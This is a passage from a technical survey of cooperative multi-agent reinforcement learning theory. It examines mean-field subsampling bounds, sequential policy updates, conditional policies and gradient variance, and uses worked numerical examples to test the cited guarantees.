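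r̃/(1 − γ)² × √( (N − k + 1)/(2Nk) × ln( 40 r̃ |S| |A| |A_g| k^(|A|+1/2) / (1 − γ)² ) ) + 4/√k,

where r̃ is the largest team reward in one step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of local states and actions, and |A_g| is the number of global actions. Apart from the logarithm, this is of order 1/√k, and it does not grow with N beyond a fixed limit.

The proof has three steps. First, two groups of agents with similar shares in each state and action have similar Q-values, even if the groups differ in size. Their Q-values differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest local reward times the distance between their shares. Second, the shares in a random sample of k agents are within order 1/√k of the shares in the whole team. For the same reason, pollsters need about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. The factor (N − k + 1)/N corrects for sampling without replacement. Third, nearly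 correct Q-values lead to nearly optimal actions, and the losses at each time step add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest one.

#### A rate, but not a usable number

For N = 1,000, the factor √((N − k + 1)/(2Nk)) is 0.22 at k = 10 and 0.067 at k = 100, but the rest of the bound is much larger. With γ = 0.9, r̃ = 1, two local states, two local actions and two global actions, the full bound at k = 100 is about 32. Total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so even a policy with zero reward would satisfy this bound. The bound drops below 10 only when k reaches about 580, more than half the team.

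The bound shows how the error scales with the sample size k and the number of agents. At k = 100, the bound rises only from 32 to 33.5 when the team grows from a thousand to a million agents. Quadrupling k roughly halves the bound. But for large teams, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1, a tenth of the maximum, takes samples of about 200,000 agents.

The same caution applies to running time. With k proportional to the logarithm of N, training time grows only as a power of log N, which Anand and colleagues describe as an exponential speedup. For a million agents, the sample is then about 14, for which the bound is 79. The theorem also prescribes far too many simulated next states per table entry to be practical, about 4 × 10²² for k = 100 in the binary example. Smaller values can work in practice, and reward rose steadily with k in Anand and colleagues' simulations.

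#### Separate samples can break coordination

The supervisor example shows a more serious problem with the theorem. Suppose exactly half the workers prefer each site and k is odd. The best plan is for the supervisor always to go to L and for every worker to carry the tool for L, which earns 0.95 per visit. Under SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, the supervisor goes to the site that most of its sample prefers, which is equally likely to be L or R. Each worker uses a different sample to guess where the supervisor will go, and picks the tool for that site. Whichever site the worker guesses, the tool fits only half the time, so the team earns 0.50 per visit.

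This loss does not shrink as k grows, unless the sample is the whole team. At γ = 0.9 it adds up to about 2.1. The theorem's bound is about 1.35 for a million workers and samples of about 100,000, so the theorem cannot hold when agents draw separate samples. The proof outline bounds the loss from a joint action based on a single sample, but each deployed agent uses its own.

This is the "both left or both right" problem again, with sampling noise causing the disagreement. The loss in this example would vanish if the supervisor announced its choice before the workers picked their tools. Anand and colleagues also describe variants in which the agents share their randomness. Anyone relying on the 1/√k rate should check that the agents act on a common sample or signal.

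### Extensions published in 2026

Two later papers relax parts of this model. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) presents GMFS, an algorithm for agents that influence one another to different degrees. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) presents ALTERNATING-MARL, an algorithm that restricts what the local agents can see. Every method in the table uses a central learner for training, but the benchmarks differ.

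| Method | What agents observe when acting | What training uses | What the learned policy is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field control (Gu and colleagues) | Own state and the team's state shares | Dynamics of an infinite team | Best shared policy that responds smoothly to the shares |
| SUBSAMPLE-MFQ | Global state and a fresh sample of local states, including their own | Simulator with k local agents | Best joint policy with the full state visible |
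| GMFS | Own state and k sampled neighbours' states | Simulator with k + 1 agents | A greedy policy that assumes helpful neighbours |
| ALTERNATING-MARL | Global agent: own state and k local states; local agents: own state and global state | Simulator with k local agents | Each side's best change of policy while the other side's stays fixed |

#### Agents that influence one another unequally

A graphon is a function W(x, y) that gives the strength of the link between agents at positions x and y. For cars on a road, W might fall exponentially with the distance between them. An agent's next state and reward depend on its own state and action and on the share of other agents in each state, weighted by W. Unlike in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, agents can affect one another directly.

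In GMFS, each agent samples k others with probabilities proportional to these weights. A car mostly samples nearby cars, so the plain average over its sample estimates the weighted average it needs. Uniform sampling would give too much weight to distant cars. The error bound is again of order 1/√k and does not depend on N. For γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and binary local spaces, the bound is at least 74 at k = 100, again far above the maximum possible discounted return of 10.

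The more important question is what the learned policy is close to. GMFS learns one Q-function for an agent's own reward, given its state, its action and the states and actions of its sampled neighbours. When it acts, the agent sees its neighbours' states but not their actions. It picks the action with the highest Q-value, assuming its neighbours will take the actions that are best for it.

The row of machines fits this model, but the rule fails on it. Servicing a machine mainly benefits its neighbours, and each agent assumes that the neighbouring agents will service their own machines whatever it does, so every agent stops servicing. The theorem's benchmark is the policy that follows the same rule without sampling, and that policy never services either. The learned policy can therefore match the benchmark while the team earns less than a tenth of what it could. The paper defines an optimal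 policy as one that maximises the team's return, but the benchmark need not be optimal in this sense.

#### Alternating updates and approximate equilibria

Anand and Karmarkar keep the global agent and the interchangeable local agents, but local agents no longer sample one another, and each sees only its own state and the global agent's. The best joint policy may need information that no agent has, so Anand and Karmarkar aim for an approximate Nash equilibrium among the policies that the agents can carry out.

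Training alternates between the global agent's policy and the policy shared by the local agents. With the local policy fixed, the global agent learns its best response by Q-learning on k sampled agents. Improving the local policy with the global policy fixed is harder, because the global agent reacts to the states of k local agents and its action cannot be predicted from one local agent's state alone. The learner therefore simulates k local agents, all using the same policy, and updates them one at a time within each step.

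A new policy replaces the old one only if it raises the estimated team value by more than 2η. Since all agents share the same reward, every accepted change raises the same quantity, which cannot exceed r̃/(1 − γ), so the process must stop. The theorem guarantees that the final Nash gap is at most 2η, where η is of order 1/√k and does not depend on N. The number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of local actions.

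In the same binary example with k = 100, 2η is about 259. No value exceeds 10, so no change can pass the test. The algorithm stops in the first round and returns its starting policy, in which everyone acts at random. The theorem still holds, because this policy is a 259-approximate equilibrium. A change could pass only if k were above roughly 78,000, so practical use requires a much smaller tolerance than the one in the theorem.

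A joint policy with a small Nash gap can be close to a poor equilibrium, like the inferior corner of the two-agent game. If site L gave twice the reward of site R, alternating updates that reached "everyone goes to R with the tool for R" would stay there, however large the sample.

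## The order in which agents update their policies

ALTERNATING-MARL holds one side's policy fixed while the other side improves. Most of the other methods described so far let all agents update at once, from the same data. This is fast, but changes that make sense individually can together lower the team's reward. Agents that update in turn avoid this problem, though they may still end at a poor equilibrium. If they also see one another's choices when they act, it becomes possible to guarantee a global optimum.

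### All agents at once

Kuba and colleagues give a small example in which two agents share a reward equal to the product of their actions, a₁a₂. Each agent draws its action from a normal distribution with variance 1 and learns the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Agent 1 can increase the expected reward by raising its mean, because agent 2's mean is positive, and agent 2 can increase it by lowering its mean, because agent 1's is negative.

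Suppose each agent moves its mean by 1, the largest step the example allows. Either move alone would raise the expected reward to 0.1875. Together, the moves change the means to 0.75 and −0.75 and lower the expected reward to −0.5625, nine times worse than at the start.

The gradients in the example are correct, but the steps are too long. If each agent moves its mean by η times its slope, the expected reward changes by 0.125η − 0.0625η², which is positive for η between 0 and 2. The moves in the example correspond to η = 4.

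When agents update simultaneously, the largest safe step can shrink as the team grows. Suppose N agents run generators that must together meet a demand for power, and the team's loss is the square of the gap between output and demand. If output is one unit short, each agent would do best to produce one more unit if the others changed nothing. If ten agents all do so, output overshoots by nine units and the loss rises from 1 to 81. If each agent closes only a fraction η of the gap, the new gap is 1 − Nη, so the loss falls only if η is below 2/N.

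Even so, simultaneous updating is common. MAPPO uses it and limits each agent's step by clipping, a technique from the single-agent method PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Clipping removes an agent's incentive to change the probability of a sampled action by more than a set proportion, often 20%. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses simultaneous updates and argues that clipping makes them safe. But the limit applies to each agent separately. If ten agents each raise the probability of their sampled action by 20%, the probability of the joint action rises by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2.

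### Taking turns

Kuba and colleagues' two algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, update agents one at a time in a random order, and each agent takes into account the new policies of the agents updated before it. In the product game, agent 1 first moves its mean to 0.75. Because that mean is now positive, agent 2 raises its own to 1.25, and the expected reward becomes about 0.94.

The guarantee extends a bound from trust region policy optimisation, a single-agent method that limits how far each update moves the policy. Let π be the old joint policy and π̄ the new one. The derivation has four steps.

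1. The change in return, J(π̄) − J(π), equals the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages, A(s, a), along the states and actions that the new policy produces.
2. The agents have data only from states that the old policy visited. Using those states instead introduces an error of at most C × D. Here D is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the old and new joint policies in any state, and C = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)².
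3. The advantage decomposition lemma splits the expected advantage into L₁ + … + L_N. Each L_m is the expected gain from agent m's new policy when agents 1 to m − 1 already follow their new ones.
4. For product policies, the joint divergence D is at most the sum of the agents' own largest divergences, D₁ + … + D_N.

Together these steps give

J(π̄) ≥ J(π) + (L₁ − CD₁) + … + (L_N − CD_N).

Agent m chooses its new policy to maximise L_m − CD_m. If it keeps its old policy, both terms are zero, so the maximum cannot be negative. Later agents' updates do not change this, because L_m does not depend on them. The return therefore never falls from one round to the next.

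The exact version of this update changes policies very slowly. With γ = 0.9 and advantages of at most 1, C is 360. An agent's possible gain grows at most in proportion to the change in its probabilities, while the penalty grows at least with the square of that change. As a result, no agent changes the probability of an action by more than (1 − γ)/(4γ), or about 0.028, in one round. An agent that chooses an action with probability 1/2 needs at least 18 rounds to raise that probability to 1.

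Practical versions use looser limits. HATRPO replaces the penalty with a cap on the average KL divergence over states, and HAPPO uses clipping. Zhong and colleagues prove that such versions can keep the guarantee. Their framework allows any penalty that is never negative and is zero, with zero slope, when the policy doesn't change. The proof requires each agent to have a separate policy for every state. If an update would do harm in some state, the agent can keep its old policy there, so the best permitted update has a non-negative advantage in every state. The team's value therefore cannot fall in any state, even without the large constant C.

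This result assumes exact advantages, exact maximisation and agents that all see the full state. A neural policy uses the same weights in many states, so improving it in one state can make it worse in another. In practice, the agents take only a few gradient steps on sampled data.

#### What simultaneous updates would need

Agents that update all at once can have the same guarantee if they take smaller steps. Each agent then estimates its gain as if the others kept their old policies. The sum of these estimates can differ from the true joint advantage, but for product policies the difference is at most

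(N − 1) × max|A| / (1 − γ) × (D₁ + … + D_N).

Adding (N − 1) max|A| / (1 − γ) to C therefore restores monotonic improvement. With γ = 0.9 and advantages of at most 1, C rises from 360 to 450 for ten agents and to 1,350 for a hundred. Under the cautious bound, taking turns reduces the penalty only a little for small teams. The reduction is larger in a game with only one state. There, the return cannot fall when agents take turns, even without a penalty, while simultaneous updates may need a penalty that grows with N.

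A monotonic-improvement theorem can also be true without ever guaranteeing an improvement. *SAT* (2026), which applies sequential updates to teams of language models, proves a bound whose penalty is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The largest possible gain is proportional to the same square root and is smaller than the penalty whenever γ is above 1/2, so in that range the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any step size.

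### What taking turns converges to

Kuba and colleagues prove that the policies of the exact algorithm have at least one limit point and that every limit point is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every action's probability stays above a fixed minimum and that every update order has a positive probability. It gives no convergence rate. A random order eventually puts every agent first in a round, where it only has to determine whether it can improve the return alone. *SeeUPO* (2026) calls the random order crucial for general cooperative games. It uses a fixed order in a narrower setting without state transitions, where agents always act in the same sequence and backward induction is possible.

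The order in which agents update can determine whether the team reaches a good or a poor equilibrium. In the two-agent game that pays 2 for (a,a) and 1 for (b,b), suppose agent 1 initially chooses a with probability 0.6 and agent 2 with probability 0.2, and each update is a full best response. If agent 1 updates first, the team settles on (b,b), but if agent 2 updates first, it settles on (a,a).

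- If agent 1 updates first, it sees a partner who mostly plays b and switches to b. Agent 2 then does the same, and the team earns 1.
- If agent 2 updates first, it sees a partner who usually plays a and switches to a. Agent 1 follows, and the team earns 2.
- If both update at once, agent 1 switches to b and agent 2 to a. In the next round they swap, and they continue to mismatch forever, earning 0.

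When agents take turns updating their policies, they no longer cycle endlessly, and the team's reward rises in every round until they reach an equilibrium. But once they are at (b,b), no update order gets them out.

### The cost of N updates per round

One batch of data and one estimate of the joint advantage can serve all N updates. Agent m needs to know how good its actions are when its predecessors follow their new policies, but they followed their old ones when the data was collected. It corrects for this by multiplying each sample's advantage by

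M = (new probability of the predecessors' actions) / (old probability of the predecessors' actions).

M is a product of one ratio per predecessor, so each agent can multiply M by its own ratio and pass on a single number per sample. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) builds on the same product of ratios. The possible range of M widens quickly with the number of agents. If every predecessor raises the probability of its sampled action by 20%, M is about 5 for the tenth agent and about 70 million for the hundredth.

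The updates themselves cannot run in parallel. If each takes one second, a round takes 10 seconds for 10 agents and 100 seconds for 100 agents, compared with one second if all agents update at once on separate machines. Zhong and colleagues measured the overhead and concluded that it need not be a concern, although the largest team in their benchmarks had 27 agents.

There are two ways to avoid this chain of corrections. The first is to train one agent at a time while the others stay fixed, collecting new data before each switch. The active agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that the objective never falls in an idealised version of this scheme. The data needs no reweighting, but a full round over N agents takes N batches.

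A second approach is to train a central policy, called a guider, in which agents choose their actions in sequence, and to have decentralised learners follow it. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) proves monotonic improvement for this method with tabular policies. The learners can all update in parallel, and their updates are equivalent to sequential ones.

Updating agents in turn also conflicts with parameter sharing, in which several agents use one network. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that when agents share parameters within groups, the first agent to update in a group also changes the policies of the others before their turn comes. The ratios that later agents compute are then wrong.

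Separate parameters avoid this and allow agents to specialise. Kuba and colleagues describe a game in which the team earns 1 only if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse. If all agents must use the same policy, the best they can do is choose at random, which earns 2/2ᴺ on average. For ten agents that is about 0.002, while separate policies can earn 1. (Giving a shared network each agent's identity as an input can reduce this problem.)

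### Policies that condition on earlier agents' actions

HATRPO agents use the order only during training, and they choose their actions independently afterwards. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also use the order when agents act. Agent m's policy is πᵐ(aₘ | s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁), so it sees the state and the choices that agents 1 to m − 1 have just made. (The paper's set-up writes the joint policy as a product of policies that depend only on the state, but the policies it analyses are the conditional ones.)

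In each of K rounds, the agents update one after another. Agent m multiplies the current probability of each action by exp(Qᵐ/β_K) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Qᵐ is the estimated value of that action given the preceding agents' actions. β_K is constant within a run and proportional to √K, so the steps are smaller in longer runs. The policies are softmax functions of fixed features, so each update is approximate.

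The proof measures the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one. The agents start with uniform policies, so this is at most log|A| per agent and N log|A| for the team, where |A| is the number of actions per agent. Each round with a large shortfall from the optimum uses up some of that distance, so the shortfall cannot stay large for long. Without estimation errors, a policy picked at random from the K rounds falls short of the best joint policy by an amount of order

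(NB / (1 − γ)) × √(log|A| / K),

where B is the largest estimated Q-value. The paper's introduction states the rate without B, which amounts to setting B = 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Q-values can reach 1/(1 − γ). The table shows what this rate implies for |A| = 5, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1, where the best possible return is at most 10.

| Agents | Rounds if B = 1 | Rounds if B = 10 | Single-agent updates if B = 10 |
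|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| 100 | 1.6 million | 160 million | 16 billion |

These figures leave out the constant factor in the proof, which would double them. The number of rounds grows as N² and the number of single-agent updates as N³. Applying the same argument to a central learner that treats the team as one agent reduces the number of rounds by a factor of N, but each round then involves |A|ᴺ joint actions.

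Estimation errors can bring back the exponential growth. The full bound multiplies them by concentrability coefficients, which compare how often the optimal policy and the current policy take each combination of actions. At the start, when the current policy is uniform, the coefficient for m agents is |A|^(m/2) if the optimal policy is deterministic and both policies visit states equally often. With five actions per agent, that is 3,125 for ten agents and about 10³⁵ for a hundred. The sample complexity is polynomial in N, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, only if the coefficients stay small.

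#### Why this does not contradict the counterexamples

The theorem covers conditional policies, so it does not guarantee that product policies reach the global optimum. In the two-agent game, for example, independent agents cannot leave the corner where both almost always play b.

A conditional policy gives agent 2 one probability of playing a when agent 1 has played a, and another when agent 1 has played b. If agent 1 has played a, agent 2's best reply is also a, which earns 2 instead of 0. Agent 2 can learn this reply without changing what it does after b. Once it gives this reply more than half the time, agent 1 expects to earn more than 1 from playing a and switches to it, so the agents don't stay stuck at (b,b) as independent agents do.

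Like the transformer policies that Amato describes, these agents need one another's choices every time they act. If each agent sends its choice to everyone after it, a team of ten sends 45 messages per step and a team of a hundred sends 4,950. If all agents see the full state, they can avoid these messages by storing every predecessor's policy and using the same random numbers, which lets each agent work out what its predecessors will choose. This doesn't work when agents see only part of the state, because they don't know what their predecessors observed.

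### Bayesian-network policies

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams*, study the cases between these extremes. They represent the joint policy as a Bayesian network, a directed graph without cycles in which each agent sees the global state and the actions of its parents. A graph with no edges gives a product policy, while one with an edge between every pair of agents can represent any joint policy, as in the scheme of Zhao and colleagues.

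Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed graph, gradient ascent with a regularising term reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own conditional policy. The stated number of iterations is correct for a graph without edges, but for other graphs it omits a factor that the supporting lemma requires to account for the number of joint actions of an agent's parents.

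A second theorem compares the learned policy with the best joint policy. It divides the team into G subteams, with every pair of agents connected within a subteam and no edges between subteams. It then tries to write the reward and the transition probabilities as sums of G terms, each of which depends on the state and on one subteam's actions. Let ε_r and ε_P be the largest errors of these two sums. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy met in training falls short of the optimum by at most

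ε + 2G × ( ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ|S|ε_P / (1 − γ)² ),

where |S| is the number of states and ε shrinks with more iterations. The second term is an error floor. With a single subteam both errors are zero, and the guarantee is global. Splitting the team more finely can increase the errors but reduces a factor in the number of iterations, the square of

2^|C₁| + … + 2^|C_G| − G,

where |C₁|, …, |C_G| are the subteams' sizes. Before squaring, this is 1,023 for one subteam of ten agents, 15 for five pairs and 10 for ten single agents. The number of iterations also contains the square of the number of joint actions of the whole team, however the team is split. For ten agents with five actions each, that is about 10¹⁴.

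In the two-agent game, treating the pair as one subteam removes the trap. Treating the agents as two subteams makes ε_r equal to 0.75, the error of the best additive fit. The floor is then 3/(1 − γ), which is correct but uninformative as a bound because the team can earn at most 2/(1 − γ). Independent agents can lose half the reward in this game.

The bound can also be uninformative when splitting the team does no harm. Chen and colleagues test a game in which each agent has two local states and moves to state 0 with probability 0.95 if it takes action 0 and 0.05 if it takes action 1. No agent affects another's state, but the probability of a joint next state is a product of the agents' probabilities, which a sum cannot reproduce. For two agents, the smallest possible ε_P is about 0.20.

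If the agents also had separate rewards, each would face its own single-agent problem, and independent policies would lose no reward. With γ = 0.9, the floor would still be about 290, even though the total reward could not exceed 10. A high floor is therefore weak evidence that agents need to see one another's actions.

The errors were more useful for ranking graphs. With five agents, a group of four plus one single agent did about as well as a fully connected team, a pair plus a group of three did worse, and independent agents did worst. Subteams with smaller estimated errors generally performed better. The exception was a team of three, where a pair plus a single agent had smaller errors than three independent agents but learned a slightly worse policy.

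For larger problems, Chen and colleagues connect nearby agents, up to a fixed number of edges, and update the graph as the agents move. In a predator–prey task with 15 agents, a team with 50 edges did better than teams with no edges or all 105 possible edges. The fully connected team did worst, although it can represent every joint policy that the others can.

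## Gradient noise and the samples each agent needs

In practice, agents must estimate the advantages used in their policy updates from a limited number of episodes. When a team shares one reward, each agent's estimate also varies with its teammates' sampled actions.

Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and the team earns one point for every 1. Each agent has a single softmax parameter, so ∇ log πᵢ is +1/2 when it chooses 1 and −1/2 when it chooses 0. Agent i subtracts the average reward, N/2, from the team's reward and multiplies the result by its ∇ log πᵢ. The average of this estimate is the true gradient, 1/4. But the random choices of the other N − 1 agents also affect the reward, which gives the estimate a variance of (N − 1)/16.

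Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, so with N agents the noise is still as large as the signal when n = N − 1, which is 9 episodes for ten agents and 999 for a thousand. Dividing the reward by N does not help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

### Why the variance grows with N

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen et al., 2021) bounds this noise for any shared reward. It compares two estimates of agent i's gradient, one that multiplies ∇ log πᵢ by the full Q(s, a) and one that multiplies it by Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), the average of Q over the other agents' actions.

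1. Both estimates have the same expected value, so their variances differ by the expected value of ‖∇ log πᵢ‖² × (Q − Q̄ᵢ)².
2. If Bᵢ is the largest size of ∇ log πᵢ, this difference is at most Bᵢ² times the variance that the other agents' actions cause in Q.
3. By the advantage decomposition lemma, the joint advantage is a sum of one term per agent. Each term averages to zero given the earlier agents' actions, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add.
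4. Agent j's term is an average over the later agents' actions, and averaging cannot increase variance. Its variance is therefore at most εⱼ², where εⱼ is the largest advantage that agent j's action can have when everyone else's action is fixed.

If ε is the largest εⱼ, the excess variance is at most

(N − 1)(εBᵢ)².

In the counting game, ε and Bᵢ are both 1/2, so the bound is (N − 1)/16, which equals the variance found above. For whole episodes, Kuba and colleagues divide the bound by 1 − γ², which adds up the variances of separate time steps. Steps from the same episode are correlated, so the true excess variance can be larger.

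### What a counterfactual baseline removes

COMA's baseline averages the value over agent i's actions while holding the other agents' actions fixed. In the counting game, subtracting this baseline leaves only agent i's own contribution, so the estimate is exactly 1/4 in every episode. In general, Kuba and colleagues prove that COMA's excess variance is at most (εᵢBᵢ)²/(1 − γ²), which does not contain N.

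COMA's baseline weights the values of agent i's actions only by their probabilities, so it does not minimise variance. The lowest-variance baseline gives more weight to rare actions because they produce large values of ∇ log πᵢ. For example, suppose an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and gives a variance of 1,015, while the optimal baseline is about 43.7 and gives 673. When Kuba and colleagues added the optimal baseline to multi-agent PPO, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by two-thirds on one StarCraft map, but by only 3% on a simulated hopping robot with three agents.

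A baseline's excess variance is proportional to its squared distance from the optimal baseline, so a baseline reduces noise whenever it is closer to the optimum than zero is. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a similar comparison to give a sufficient condition for a counterfactual term to outperform the raw shared reward.

These results assume an exact critic. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* lists COMA among the methods whose variance still grows with N, which contradicts the theorem if the critic is exact. The claim is more plausible with a learned critic, because the critic must separate the agents' effects using the same noisy returns.

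COMA's critic also needs the joint action as an input. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) instead uses a critic that estimates only state values, and compares the states that would follow from an agent's different actions. In a network, one agent's action changes only a small part of the state, so the computation needed to construct each alternative does not grow with N.

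### Rewards that require everyone to agree

A baseline cannot remove all the noise that teammates cause. If agent i's best action depends on what the others do, its gradient changes with their choices even after the baseline is subtracted. An extreme case is the N-agent version of the two-agent game, where the reward is 2 if all choose a, 1 if all choose b and 0 otherwise.

Under uniform play, the gradient with respect to each agent's probability of choosing a is only 1/2ᴺ⁻¹. An agent estimates it from one episode by multiplying the reward by ∇ log πᵢ, which is +2 for a and −2 for b. The estimate is therefore +4 if all agents choose a, −2 if all choose b and 0 otherwise. Each of the first two outcomes has probability 1/2ᴺ, so the variance is about (16 + 4)/2ᴺ. The squared gradient is 4/4ᴺ, so the agents need about 5 × 2ᴺ episodes before the standard error of the average estimate falls to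 the size of the gradient.

| Agents | Gradient | Episodes until noise equals signal | The same with the best baseline | Most one agent can gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | about 20 | about 10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 5,120 | 2,560 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 5.2 million | 2.6 million | 0.000001 |

In 5,120 episodes, ten agents will on average all choose a about five times and all choose b about five times. Every agent computes the same estimate, so they all move in the same direction. They move towards b if the all-b episodes outnumber the all-a episodes by more than two to one, which happens in about 13% of batches of this size.

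COMA's baseline is optimal here, but it only halves the number of episodes needed. Once the baseline is subtracted, agent i's estimate depends only on the other agents' actions. It is +2 if they all choose a, −1 if they all choose b and 0 otherwise.

The number of samples needed depends on the variance relative to the squared gradient, so a bound on the variance alone can be misleading. As agents are added, the variance shrinks and the linear bound of Kuba and colleagues holds easily, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

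The 2017 paper by Lowe and colleagues that introduced MADDPG contains a similar proposition. Each agent has two actions, initially chooses each with probability 1/2, and receives a reward only when all agents choose the same action. The probability that a gradient estimate from one sample points in a useful direction falls in proportion to 1/2ᴺ. The game above has the same property, since an episode points the agents towards a only if all of them chose a. Its unequal rewards also matter, because if agreeing on either action gave the same reward, the gradient at 1/2 would be zero and no number of samples would favour either action.

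Decentralisation is not the only cause of this difficulty. If only one joint action earns a reward and nothing indicates which one, a central controller must also try about half of the 2ᴺ joint actions on average to find it.

### Guidance from a model of the system

Engineers often know roughly what a well-run system looks like, even if they don't know how each agent should act. Yang and Liu's Descent-Guided Policy Gradient uses this knowledge to give each agent a less noisy signal. A model supplies a reference state x̃ for system quantities x, such as server loads. The method takes half the squared distance between x and x̃ and differentiates it with respect to each agent's action.

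For example, suppose two servers have capacities of 30 and 10 and the total load is 20. The reference splits the load in proportion to capacity, giving 15 and 5. If the loads are 12 and 8, an agent that sent a unit task to the smaller server gets a signal of +3, because that server is 3 above its reference. An agent that sent its task to the larger server gets −3. Each signal depends only on the server that the agent chose. The agent then follows

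(1 − α) × the usual policy gradient − α × the gradient of the deviation,

where the weight α is between 0 and 1.

Yang and Liu prove, under three assumptions about the system and its reference, that the right α reduces the variance from order N to order 1.

| Assumption | In cloud scheduling | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The expected squared change in each system quantity at each step has a limit that does not depend on N | Each server receives few new tasks if the agents spread them out | All N agents learn to prefer the same server |
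| The reference does not depend on the policies | The program treats the reference as a constant when it computes gradients | Policies that leave work unfinished change the total load, and so the reference |
| Moving towards the reference raises the team's expected return | Moving towards balanced loads reduces a measure of imbalance | The model describes a state that is not good for the team |

The last assumption is the strongest. Even for cloud scheduling, the proof covers only the measure of imbalance, and Yang and Liu assume that reducing this measure also raises the return.

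A badly chosen reference can make a team perform worse, as an example from road traffic shows. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Drivers who each minimise their own travel time all take the second road and spend an hour on it, whereas an even split averages 45 minutes. Yang and Liu suggest both the selfish equilibrium and the system-optimal flow as possible references for traffic, but guidance towards the equilibrium would increase the average travel time of an evenly split team.

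The assumption also fails in the matching game. If the reference is "all choose a", a team at "all choose b" loses its reward of 1 as soon as one agent moves towards a. Whoever supplies the reference must also know the solution already. Many tasks outside engineering, such as games against skilled opponents, have no simple model that identifies good states in advance.

#### Limits of the variance theorem

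A fraction (1 − α)² of the usual gradient estimate's variance remains. Yang and Liu fix α at 0.9 for teams of 100 or more, which leaves 1% of the variance, but this remainder still grows in proportion to N. To keep it constant, α must approach 1 as agents are added.

The formula for the best α assumes that the usual estimate and the deviation estimate are negatively correlated. Once the usual estimate is noisy enough, the formula gives a value above 1, outside the allowed range. The variance within the range is then lowest as α approaches 1, where the agents ignore the team's reward and follow the reference. But the sample complexity theorem requires α to stay fixed below 1 and the variance to stay of order 1, and the proof does not show that both are possible for large teams. The method did learn quickly in tests with up to 1,500 agents, probably because following the reference was already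 a good strategy in those tasks.

By another theorem, the guidance preserves the stationary points of J. The proof implies that, at any stationary point, the system matches the reference in every state it visits. But a perfectly even split of indivisible tasks is usually impossible, and a reference from a simplified model may be slightly wrong. In either case, the guidance can pull the team away from its best policy. In a test with 50 agents, the final reward was slightly better with α = 0.2 (−8.75) than with α = 0.8 (−9.04).

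The theorem guarantees a policy within ε of the optimum after on the order of 1/ε³ iterations, and N does not appear explicitly in this bound. It assumes that the distance to the optimum is at most a constant κ times the size of the gradient, which rules out inferior stationary points. No finite κ satisfies this assumption throughout the matching game. With ten agents, satisfying it at uniform play alone requires κ to be at least 323, and the iteration bound has a factor of κ⁴, which is then at least about 10¹⁰.

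### When more agents reduce the samples needed

In some theorems, by contrast, each agent needs fewer samples as N grows. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Natural Policy Gradient with Variance Reduction for Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm, MDNPG, reaches a gradient of size ε in order 1/(Nε³) iterations. Each agent collects one trajectory per iteration, so doubling the number of agents halves the trajectories each must collect, which is called linear speed-up. The total over all agents stays at order 1/ε³.

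The agents share far more than a team of separate local policies would. Every agent observes the global state and the joint action, and stores a copy of the whole team's parameters. At each iteration, agent i does the following:

1. It samples a trajectory using its own copy of the joint policy.
2. It estimates the gradient from its own reward, reusing its previous estimate to reduce noise.
3. It averages its gradient information with its neighbours' and takes a natural gradient step.
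4. It averages its parameters with its neighbours'.

Each agent collects its own independent samples of the same problem. In a team with one policy per agent, each trajectory involves all N agents, so an iteration requires N runs of the whole system. Simulators can do these runs in parallel, but a single physical system must do them one after another, which cancels the speed-up. If each agent's policy has 10,000 parameters, each agent in a team of 1,000 must also send its neighbours vectors of 10 million numbers.

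The speed-up is more convincing in the other setting that Chen and colleagues study. Agents in separate, similar environments learn one common policy, so each new agent adds data about the same parameters. When the agents learn N distinct policies, each new agent also adds parameters to learn, and the constants in the bound grow.

The constant G bounds the squared norm of ∇ log π for the joint policy. For a product policy, this is the sum of the agents' individual squared norms, so G grows in proportion to N. If everything else about each agent stays the same, the main numerator in the bound on the squared gradient grows as N⁴, while the speed-up divides it by only N^(2/3). The matrix in the natural gradient step splits into one block per agent, and using this structure reduces the numerator's growth to order N, which still outweighs the speed-up.

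The rate also applies only after a minimum number of iterations, about

2 × 10⁹ × N² / (1 − ρ²)⁹,

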